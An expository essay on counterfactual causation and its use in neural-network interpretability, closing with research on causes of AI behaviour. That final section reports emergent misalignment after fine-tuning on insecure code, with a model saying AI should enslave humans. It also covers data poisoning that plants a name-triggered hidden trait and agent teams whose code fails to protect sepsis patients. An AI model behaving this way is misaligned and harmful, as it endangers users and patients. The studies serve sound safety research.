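The other argument doesn't depend on how we rank worlds. Someone holding a cup over a hard floor says that it would fall if she released it. According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that it wouldn't, so it might not fall. Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that "it would fall" and "it might not fall" can't both be true, so it is false that the cup would fall. By the same reasoning, it is false that the alarm would have stayed silent if Nora had not pressed the switch, because it might have sounded anyway.

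It is natural to reply that such a small chance doesn't matter. Hájek answers with a coin that has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. Suppose this is high enough to make it true that the coin would land heads. If someone tossed it 100 million times, then the first toss would land heads, and so would the second, and so on. It follows that every toss would land heads. But the chance of that is:

*0.999999^100,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴*

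It is therefore almost certain that at least one toss would land tails, so the same rule also implies that not every toss would land heads. To avoid this contradiction, we must deny either that a high chance is enough for "would", or that if two things would each happen, both would happen. Hájek denies that a high chance is enough. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises with more tosses.

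Most counterfactuals would be false even if determinism were true, because their "if" parts are imprecise. Hájek imagines a fragile glass with one tough spot on its base. The claim that the glass would break if someone struck it is false, because the blow might land on the tough spot. Likewise, "if Nora had not pressed the switch" covers a huge number of microscopic states, and in a few of them the water boils anyway.

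Hájek doesn't want people to stop using counterfactuals. He compares them to saying it is two o'clock when it is 1:58. But Lewis's definition of dependence requires them to be true. If it is false that the alarm would have stayed silent if Nora hadn't pressed the switch, then the alarm did not depend on her pressing it. By the same reasoning, hardly anything depends on anything else. Hájek suspects the fault lies with such definitions, not with our belief that things have causes.

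### Ignoring the strange possibilities

Lewis responded to some of these cases by holding that a remarkable coincidence makes a world less similar to ours even if it breaks no law. Hájek objects that what counts as remarkable depends on what surprises people. Lewis's rule also implies that if people tossed a fair coin 100 times, they would never get all heads, no matter how many times they repeated the 100 tosses.

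A contextualist says instead that people normally ignore such possibilities, so "the cup would fall" is true in an ordinary conversation. Similarly, someone at a party can truly say that all the beer is in the fridge, even though there is beer in shops. Hájek thinks the cases differ, because the partygoer can still insist that the remark was true when the conversation turns to all the beer in the world, whereas someone who learns about quantum mechanics feels pressure to take back the remark about the cup. But that person could reply that nobody had been talking about quantum mechanics, so the objection is not decisive.

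The problems for a theory of causation are more serious. Whether it is true that Nora set off the alarm would depend on the conversation, and it might be false in a discussion of quantum mechanics. Hájek adds that there may be no single context in which every link of a long causal chain holds.

Anyone who defines causation using counterfactuals also needs a non-causal rule for which worlds to ignore. The rule can't be to ignore worlds where something interferes, because interfering is a way of causing. A rule that ignores outcomes with less than a one-in-a-million chance is non-causal, but in a fair lottery with ten million tickets, it would exclude every possible winner. Hájek points out that if we describe a person's landing after a jump precisely enough, each exact way of landing is less probable than not landing. A probability threshold therefore works only if we first group the outcomes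 into coarse ones, such as landing and not landing.

A more drastic reply is that there are basic facts about what would have happened, even about how an untossed coin would have landed. Hájek rejects this view in *Contra counterfactism*. The view would not make a counterfactual definition of causation circular, but it conflicts with Lewis's aim of explaining such facts by what actually happens and the laws of nature.

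### Counterfactuals about chances

The most promising reply is to claim only that the alarm would have had a much lower chance of sounding if Nora had not pressed the switch. The minute chance that it would have sounded anyway doesn't make this false. Hájek accepts some counterfactuals about chances, such as that Al Gore would have improved his chances in the 2000 American election if he had campaigned harder in Florida. He is more doubtful about counterfactuals that state exact chances. A real coin, for example, can land on its edge, so its chance of landing heads is probably not exactly 1/2. Lewis's probabilistic test avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the effect's chance would have been much lower without the cause.

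The imprecision remains a problem, however, because in a few of the microscopic states in which Nora doesn't press the switch, the alarm is almost certain to sound. If a single exception makes a counterfactual false, as Hájek thinks, it is also false that the alarm would have had a low chance of sounding. We therefore need to weight the states by their probability, as Loewer does. Hájek (2025) also recommends replacing the most similar worlds with conditional chances. But conditional chances alone can't distinguish a cause from a mere sign, such as the kettle's lamp.

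Structural causal models avoid both the lamp problem and Elga's because their equations already specify the direction of causation. But the equation B := S is strictly false if the water might boil without Nora. Heitmann extends the models to handle probabilities, which solves this problem for anyone willing to start with some causal knowledge.

### Whether smaller causes are safer

Elga's argument concerns processes that involve huge numbers of particles and are hard to reverse, so it applies to a kettle as much as to a war. Lewis's theory also has trouble with single particles. If two of them collide and leave no other traces, a small miracle just after the collision can restore the actual future as easily as one just before it can preserve the actual past, so Lewis's ranking gives no direction of dependence. *The Kalam Cosmological Argument Meets The Mentaculus* (2020) reports that Albert,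 Loewer and David Papineau deny that there is any causation at the microscopic level. It describes the attempt to explain larger-scale causation through the Mentaculus as still under way. If Albert, Loewer and Papineau are right, the only causes are coarse ones, which is the opposite of what Kim's exclusion argument suggests.

Hájek's argument from chance applies at every scale, including to the decay of a single atom. His argument from imprecision also affects causes described in molecular detail, even though he accepts that under deterministic laws a counterfactual can be true if its "if" part specifies every molecule. Suppose someone thinks that the real cause of the boiling was the exact motion of the molecules in Nora's thumb. To test that claim, we have to suppose that the molecules did not move in exactly that way, which is even less precise than supposing that she did not press the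 switch. We would also have to specify exactly how they moved instead.

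## Coarse causes inside neural networks

Hájek objects that "if Nora had not pressed the switch" doesn't specify how every molecule would have moved instead, but a supposition about a computer program can specify every detail. To find out what a neural network would have done, researchers replace some of the numbers partway through its calculation with other exact numbers and run the rest as before. Mueller (2024) complains in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that researchers who use this method to study how language models work take the counterfactual theory of causation for granted and often ignore its known problems.

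A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The numbers it calculates on the way are its activations, and a language model's final numbers are logits, which are scores for the words that could come next. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how to look for the parts of the model responsible. A researcher runs the model on that sentence and stores one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

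This method is called activation patching. Researchers also ablate components, which means replacing their activations with something uninformative, such as zeros or an average over many inputs. Both methods are interventions on a structural causal model. Researchers don't have to guess the model's equations, because the program contains them all.

The claims under test, such as "this component signals to the model which name came first", are still coarse. Even in a small model, a component may pass on hundreds of numbers for each word, and a huge variety of lists could carry the same message, much as different firing patterns could realise the monkey's intention to reach. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying large networks to studying the weather or an economy, which also involve very many small variables that affect one another. Researchers who know every equation still have to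 decide how to group the numbers and what counts as changing a group.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model much smaller than current ones. The correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

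Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit, a part of the network responsible for it. It consists of 26 attention heads, components that move information from one word's position to another's. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer the final heads, called name movers, away from "John", so the name movers copy the other name.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out the other heads. Knocking out a head, like removing a war, requires choosing what to put in its place. They avoided zeros because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output. Instead they used each head's average activations over sentences with three different names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name is repeated. Averages can also be unnatural. Mueller mentions an example in which the activations of two neurons always lie on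 a circle, so their average, the centre, is a value they never take.

Let F(*C*) be the right name's average lead when only the circuit *C* is working, let *M* be the whole network, and let ∖ stand for "without". Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: F(*C*) is close to F(*M*).
- Completeness: for every set *K* of components in *C*, F(*C* ∖ *K*) is close to F(*M* ∖ *K*).
- Minimality: for every component *v* in *C*, there is a set *K* of other components in *C* such that, once *K* has gone, removing *v* as well makes a large difference to the lead.

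Despite its name, the third criterion is much less strict than Halpern's minimality condition. In the raid of 1,000 bombs, any 400 of which would destroy the town, every bomb counts as part of the cause, because if 600 others are removed, stopping one more saves the town. A bomb that fell into a distant lake is still excluded. The whole raid can therefore be one large cause with no irrelevant parts, which Halpern's definition did not allow. But researchers must choose how large a difference is enough, and Wang and colleagues accepted heads that changed the lead by as little as 1% of its original size.

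The circuit did well on faithfulness, reproducing 87% of the whole network's lead. It also passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the sets whose removal would make the circuit and the network differ most, they found some that produced a difference of up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original lead.

The network also contained backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, they expected the model to fail, but the lead fell by only 5%. Other heads that had not been copying the right name had started to do so. The researchers suspected that these backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random.

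The explanation also predicted a mistake, which is a better sign that it was broadly right. If the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To repeat both names, Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, it did so only 0.4% of the time.

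### How researchers evaluate circuits now

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, whereas many researchers now use programs that estimate the effect of each connection between components and keep those with the largest effects. Faithfulness is still a standard test, but recent studies also check whether a circuit works on other inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit containing 5% of GPT-2's connections scored 0.07 for faithfulness (higher is better) on the two-person sentences used to find it. It scored −0.41 on sentences with added filler and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on the filler sentences scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. Circuits this small explain little of the model's behavior on the sentences used to find them, and so cannot be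 taken to explain how it does the task in general.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent whether something is alive. It removes the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then searches the rest of the network for a backup. The search found almost nothing in four models, but it could have missed a backup spread over a great many connections, as noted in the paper.

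Even a perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a network can contain several circuits that reproduce its behaviour without error, and several algorithms can fit the same network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives part of the reason. It sorts connections into AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The smallest circuit that is best by one criterion then differs from the smallest that is best by the other:

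| Type of gate | Most faithful circuit | Most complete circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All its connections | Any one connection |
| OR | Any one connection | All its connections |
| ADDER | All its connections | All its connections |

Completeness here seems to mean that removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, which is not quite what Wang and colleagues meant by it. On that reading, the difference in the table is the same as the one between Mackie's sets of 400 bombs, which were just enough to destroy the town, and Halpern's sets of 601, whose removal would have saved it. Two researchers may therefore report different circuits as "the circuit" for a behaviour without either being mistaken.

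### Redundant components and broken chains

Mueller first argues that testing neurons one at a time can miss causes when an effect is overdetermined. Suppose two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, so that both together push it hardly any further. Removing either one alone changes almost nothing, so a researcher will conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of neurons would avoid this mistake, but there are far too many. If networks store some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, researchers who test neurons individually will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

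As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of this in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing any one component has a measurable effect. However, researchers normally keep only components whose effects exceed a threshold, and several small contributions could all fall below it, like the forty factories' contributions to the flood.

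One remedy is to test in both directions. Researchers can break a successful run by replacing a component's activations with those from a failing run, or repair a failing run with activations from a successful one. Breaking reveals all the inputs of an AND gate, and repairing reveals all the inputs of an OR gate. Repairing would find both of Mueller's neurons, because either is enough to excite the third. Repairing is close to Andreas and Günther's proposal to test a cause by adding it instead of removing it.

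Backups are a case of preemption, and researchers have found them in real models. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no measurement of single components in the intact network can be relied on to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part, since both may do nothing until something else fails. They therefore remove a known set of components, *S*, and measure how much this increases the importance of each remaining component, *u*:

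*score of u = (effect of removing u without S) − (effect of removing u with S present)*

Gong and colleagues tried this on the indirect-object circuit, where eight heads were already known to be backups. With the three name movers as *S*, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups specifically for the name movers.

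They also ran the test that Halpern's definition recommends for preemption. In their version of the experiment, the right name's lead was 2.57, and removing the name movers reduced it by only 0.28. But when they held the heads their method had picked out at their values in the intact network, removing the name movers reduced the lead sharply. This test is like stopping Suzy's throw while holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and its result shows that the name movers were causes after all. The method requires a known set *S* to start from, so it would not help researchers who had found neither of two redundant components.

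Mueller's second argument is that dependence may not be transitive, as in the case of the boulder and the hiker who ducked. One neuron can strongly affect a second, which strongly affects the output, yet the first can barely affect the output because it also triggers something that cancels the effect. Lewis would still count the first neuron as a cause. Mueller recommends treating each link in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

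Halpern gave conditions under which dependence is transitive. It is enough that the first component can put the second into any of its possible states, and that every path from the first to the output runs through the second. Single neurons will rarely satisfy either condition. A layer's entire output could satisfy the second, but it is usually too coarse to interpret.

Keeping only the components that affect a network's final output can leave gaps in an explanation. Researchers had found that Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists using a feature for the next item in a sequence. Their method kept only what affected the final answer, so the feature appeared in their circuit with nothing leading to it. Mueller treated the feature itself as the effect and found the missing steps. Features in the first layer detect particular numbers, those in the second detect runs of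 numbers, and those in the third detect increasing runs.

### Changing a feature through a dormant pathway

Many researchers think that networks store features as directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activations. To patch a direction, they replace the value of that combination and leave everything else about the activations unchanged. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching a direction can make a model behave as if a feature had changed without changing anything the model uses to represent that feature.

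They give an example with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units take the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is:

*y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃*

The output is always equal to the input. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect, the second could have an effect but is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Now run the network on 1 and patch in a value from a run on 5:

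| Run | *h₁* | *h₂* | *h₃* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with *h₃* patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the direction halfway between *h₁* and *h₂* patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch succeeds even though the unit that normally carries the signal still has the value 1. The difference between the two inputs appears in *h₁*, and the patch transfers part of that difference to *h₂*, which was dormant.

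Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They trained a search method to find a direction that encodes which name came first, in a layer that Wang and colleagues had thought unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one by 47% on average, yet patching the whole layer increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the 47% fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction in the network's main channel, where the name movers get their input, reduced the lead by 141%, so the model on average preferred the wrong name. Removing the part of this direction that had no effect on the output barely changed the result.

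Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that such results are illusions. Everyone agrees that *h₃* carries the signal in the three-unit network, but as a direction it also has a part that cannot affect the output. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so testing directions by removing their ineffective part would wrongly reject *h₃*. They also note that the direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues think the size of the lead is a better measure, because several components may each contribute part of the signal.

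The result for *h₃* depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than unit length. If the remaining part is rescaled to unit length, the result is 5 again. Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though, because the suspect direction also gives 5 when its remaining part is rescaled. Only one direction in this network affects the output, so both remaining parts point along it. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in their example are artificial, since rotating the axes used to describe the three units would make the suspect direction the one that carries the signal.

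Their result for the whole layer is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on how the direction is divided up. If swapping all of the layer's activations does not shift the model's output towards the other name, the layer is not how the model normally determines which name came first, unless it contains two routes that both carry this information and cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find that implausible because, by their reasoning, nearly every layer of this kind between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

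The two ways of setting total cholesterol led to different rates of disease, but here two ways of setting a feature lead to the same output by different routes, so checking the output can't reveal the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem, in which an intervention pushes a network into states that it never reaches by itself. This can be harmless. In the table above, even patching *h₃* produces such a state, since *h₁* and *h₃* are otherwise always equal. It is harmful when the new state activates a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention.

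*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment on how easily an intervention can produce the right answer through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The researchers planted hidden pathways in language models, so they knew exactly which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence. Yet on a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful interventions found by an automated search worked mainly through the planted pathways. The search accepts any intervention that produces the right answer, including those that use these pathways. The experiment shows that a successful intervention is weak evidence about how a network normally works, though it doesn't show how common such pathways are in networks where nobody has planted any.

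The same study proposes checking an intervention by holding later units within the range they have in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the effect disappears. This check identified most of the misleading successes when the hidden pathway made individual units unusually active. It resembles the historians' rule against supposing changes that nothing at the time made likely.

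### What it takes to implement a computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to answer the older philosophical question of what makes it true that a brain or a machine carries out a particular computation. The answer is roughly that intervening on a step of the computation and intervening on the matching part of the system must give matching results.

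Their example is a task that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects, where the objects in each pair are either identical or different, and has to say whether the pairs are alike in this respect. A pair of circles and a pair of squares are alike, because the objects in each pair are identical. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

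Geiger and colleagues describe a network of thirteen variables that implements this algorithm. Let the four inputs *x₁* to *x₄* each be 0 or 1. The first hidden layer contains:

*h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)* and *h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)*

The units *h₃* and *h₄* do the same for the second pair. Let *a* be *h₁ + h₂*, which is 0 if the first pair match and 1 if they don't, and let *b* be *h₃ + h₄*. If we take the two final weights of 0.99 as negative, as the task requires, the remaining layers calculate:

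*y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))*

| First pair | Second pair | *a* | *b* | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Alike |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Not alike |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Not alike |

The algorithm's first comparison corresponds to *h₁* and *h₂* together, and its result is "same" when they are equal. We can set the result to "different" by making them 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Either way, *a* is 1, so the rest of the network matches the algorithm. The match would fail if we made both units 1, because equal units should mean "same", but *a* would be 2 and the network would treat the pair as different. But no input produces that state, and Geiger and colleagues consider only values that some input produces.

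Groups of neurons in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's steps so neatly. In one network that had learned this task, researchers found a match only after they described the activations with rotated axes. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow researchers to translate the system's states one-to-one into new variables before matching them to the algorithm. Which matches this permits depends on which translations are acceptable.

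They illustrate the danger with a circuit in which one part computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. Another part compares the first pair, but its result affects nothing else, like the lamp on Nora's kettle. With a suitable translation, even this circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. But to change the first comparison, we have to change what the answering part computes rather than just set a value.

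### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any translation is allowed, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has states that would lead to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

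Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that do not solve the indirect-object task. Their algorithm for the task had one intermediate step, which detects the order of the names. They trained a flexible non-linear map to translate a network's activations into new variables. They then replaced some of those variables with their values from another sentence, translated the result back into activations, and ran the rest of the network. For untrained Pythia models, which had random weights, the outputs matched the algorithm's after 100% of these interventions at every size they tried. The smallest models matched less well after full training.

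An untrained model has no method for finding indirect objects. But its activations still contain most of the information in the sentence, so the map can learn to extract the order of the names and choose activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. Running the untrained model without intervention would have shown that the network doesn't perform this computation, since it can't do the task. That check would not help with a trained network that gets the right answers by some other method, and the theorem covers such networks.

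Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they argued that, on simple definitions of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped that requiring the right causal structure would solve it. Geiger and colleagues accept that Sutter and colleagues' theorem applies to their own definition, but they keep the definition anyway. If the match is exact, we can use it to control the network by intervening on the algorithm's steps. They conclude that a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. A good explanation should also let us predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm should be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

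This is like Woodward's view that the scarlet colour and the red colour both caused Sophie to peck, although citing the red explains more. It has a more serious drawback here. If "the network implements this algorithm" is true of every algorithm for the task, the only interesting question is which translations we allow, even though the claim sounds like a discovery about the network.

### Restricting the map

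Every restriction on the translation relies on an assumption about networks or about what we want from an explanation:

| Allowed translations | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Only groupings of whole neurons | Each feature has its own neurons |
| Rotations and similar linear maps | Networks store features as directions |
| Non-linear maps, if they are simple enough | We know how much complexity is too much |
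| Only maps that also work on new inputs | The new inputs are varied enough to expose a bad map |

Researchers most often choose linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps matched almost perfectly only for a fully trained model, and how well they matched roughly followed how well the model did the task. That is some reason to trust linear maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Using linear maps to show that networks store features linearly would also be circular. Small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a way that no linear map captures, but Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

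Some researchers restrict the maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot magnify small differences, though in general more than one map can still match the same pair of models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that matching results under intervention are not enough to locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the coarse model must match a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the fine one. They leave open how often real cases would satisfy it.

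An advantage of testing maps on new inputs is that it assumes nothing about how networks store features. Sutter and colleagues' map for the indirect-object task failed when they tested it on names that had not appeared in its training. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency.

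## Training data, safeguards and agent teams as causes of AI behaviour

Researchers can replace a few activations in a neural network and rerun the calculation in moments. Larger causes are harder to test. To find out what a set of training examples did to a model, they have to train the model again without those examples. To find out why hundreds of AI systems attacked a company, they would have to recreate the conditions of the attack and change something. In each case they also have to decide what to replace the things they remove with.

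### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for programming help with code containing security flaws that the assistant did not mention. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because nothing in the examples mentioned such views.

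Betley and colleagues tested whether training on insecure code caused the model's misalignment by fine-tuning other copies of the model on different data. Copies trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. For other copies, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a good reason to ask for it, such as a class on computer security. These copies also showed almost no misalignment.

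"The model trained on insecure code" therefore describes the cause too coarsely. Like a medium total cholesterol, it covers cases with very different effects. A better description is "the model trained on insecure code that users had not asked for and did not know about".

That description may in turn be too specific. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers got the same result in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Perhaps the proportional cause is that the assistant gave people harmful help as if it were good help. But this is a guess from a few kinds of data, and some harmful help may not have the effect.

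The effect also depends on the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. So the examples may have caused the misalignment the way a match causes a fire, with much depending on what was already there. Comparing datasets on one model can't reveal this, because the model is the same in every comparison.

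### Data that is harmless alone

The experiments on insecure code tested whole datasets. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a dataset piece by piece and adding up the results can go badly wrong.

In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. Earlier research had shown that a copy can pick up a trait from such data even if the data contain no visible sign of it, but this copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model wrote for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

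More training does not explain the difference, because training for just as long on Michael's lists alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added lists resolved an ambiguity. In Michael's lists, the name and the task of continuing a sequence always appear together, so the model could link German to either. It tends to link German to the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The other lists contain the same task without German, so the model links German to the name instead.

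Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in cases that don't involve German or hidden traits: a classifier of handwritten digits, and language models trained on examples of cheating at tasks. In one of these language models, adding examples of honest work raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model's instructions matched those in the cheating examples, but not under ordinary instructions.

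The simple counterfactual test handles the German case well. Without Michael's lists there would have been no German, and without the others there would have been none either, so both sets are causes. An auditor would be wrong to train on a suspicious set alone, see a harmless result, and conclude that the set is harmless in a larger collection. The auditor needs to know what would happen if those examples were removed from the larger collection. Training on them alone is like testing one input of an AND gate by switching it on while the other is off.

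### When no single document matters

Data-attribution methods try to say which training examples are responsible for something a model does. The most direct method is leave-one-out. Let *f*(*D*) be some measure of the behaviour after training on the dataset *D*. The effect of an example *z* is then:

*f(D) − f(D without z)*

This is the simple counterfactual test, but it also measures the size of the effect. Nobody can retrain a large model once for every document, so researchers use approximations called influence functions. These estimate how the behaviour would change if *z* counted very slightly less in training, and extrapolate from that to removing *z*.

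If thousands of documents support the same behaviour, each document's effect is close to zero. These results can all be correct and still not help someone who wants to know where the behaviour came from. The same problem arises in a landslide election, where no single vote changes the outcome.

Adding up the small effects does not solve it. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of their results, which makes it possible to check. If the clean examples match the poisoned ones in everything except the name and the trait, the model predicts that the student will show this fraction of the teacher's trait:

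*L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + n꜀))*

Here *nₚ* is the number of poisoned examples, such as Michael's lists, and *n꜀* is the number of clean ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. Clarke and colleagues set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration.

| Training data | German answers to Michael in the experiment | *L* in the statistical model |
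|---|---|---|
| Poisoned lists only (5,000) | 0% | 0.03 |
| Clean lists only | 0% | 0 |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72% | 0.76 |

With both sets present, removing one poisoned list lowers *L* by about 0.000035, and removing one clean list lowers it by less than a millionth. Multiplying each figure by the number of lists and adding the results gives about 0.18, less than a quarter of the actual 0.76. Removing the first few lists has little effect because so many others remain, but removing all of them would have a large effect.

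Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed using the Shapley value instead, so that the examples' shares add up to the total. If we treat the two sets of lists as two contributors, each gets 36 of the 72 percentage points, because neither has any effect without the other. This is a fair way to divide credit, but it could mislead an auditor. Half the credit goes to ordinary lists of numbers, and removing either set would eliminate all 72 points, not just 36.

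When a behaviour has many small sources, it is better to remove whole groups of documents and retrain. The difficulty is then in choosing the groups and deciding what should replace them. Clarke and colleagues found that the German disappeared whether they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers or simply removed them. The choice of replacement did matter in the experiment on cheating, where some collections of ordinary examples preserved part of the effect and others did not.

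### One agent or nine

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, for example by running programs. Companies increasingly have several agents work together. If a team of agents produces something unsafe that one agent would not have produced, we can ask whether the team is the cause.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this by changing the team. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore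 could not meet both goals. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent doing a whole task with a team in which a project manager agent divided the task among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about one percentage point fewer with Sonnet 4.6.

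The order changed on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So the difference that working in a team makes varies by task, even for one model.

"A team" is also a coarse description, because it doesn't specify who talks to whom or who is in charge of what. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several versions, including some in which the agents had a group chat or reviewed one another's work. In others, one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, or the manager wrote a document stating the safety requirements for the whole system. The table combines results from the five models and shows how much some arrangements raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team.

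| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Share of the gain that three behaviours account for |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The gain from the group chat was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Peer review was also unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The safety lead and the document together were the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks. If a team with a safety lead does as well as a single agent, the number of agents did not make the original team unsafe. The cause was closer to having nobody in charge of overall safety.

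This is unusually good evidence about a large cause, because the researchers set the team's structure themselves and kept the model and the task the same. The last column of the table, which concerns *why* the structure mattered, is weaker evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent in a run tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. When they compared runs that were alike in these respects, most of the single agent's advantage disappeared. They conclude that diffusion of responsibility explains much of the gap, meaning that agents in a team fail to deal with harms they would have dealt with alone.

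But nobody experimentally controlled these three behaviours. Some runs may have been more cautious than others, which would lead both to more testing and to a safer program. The language model that recorded the behaviours from the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. It was instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome and to support each judgment with a quotation, but the outcome could still have influenced its judgments. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models.

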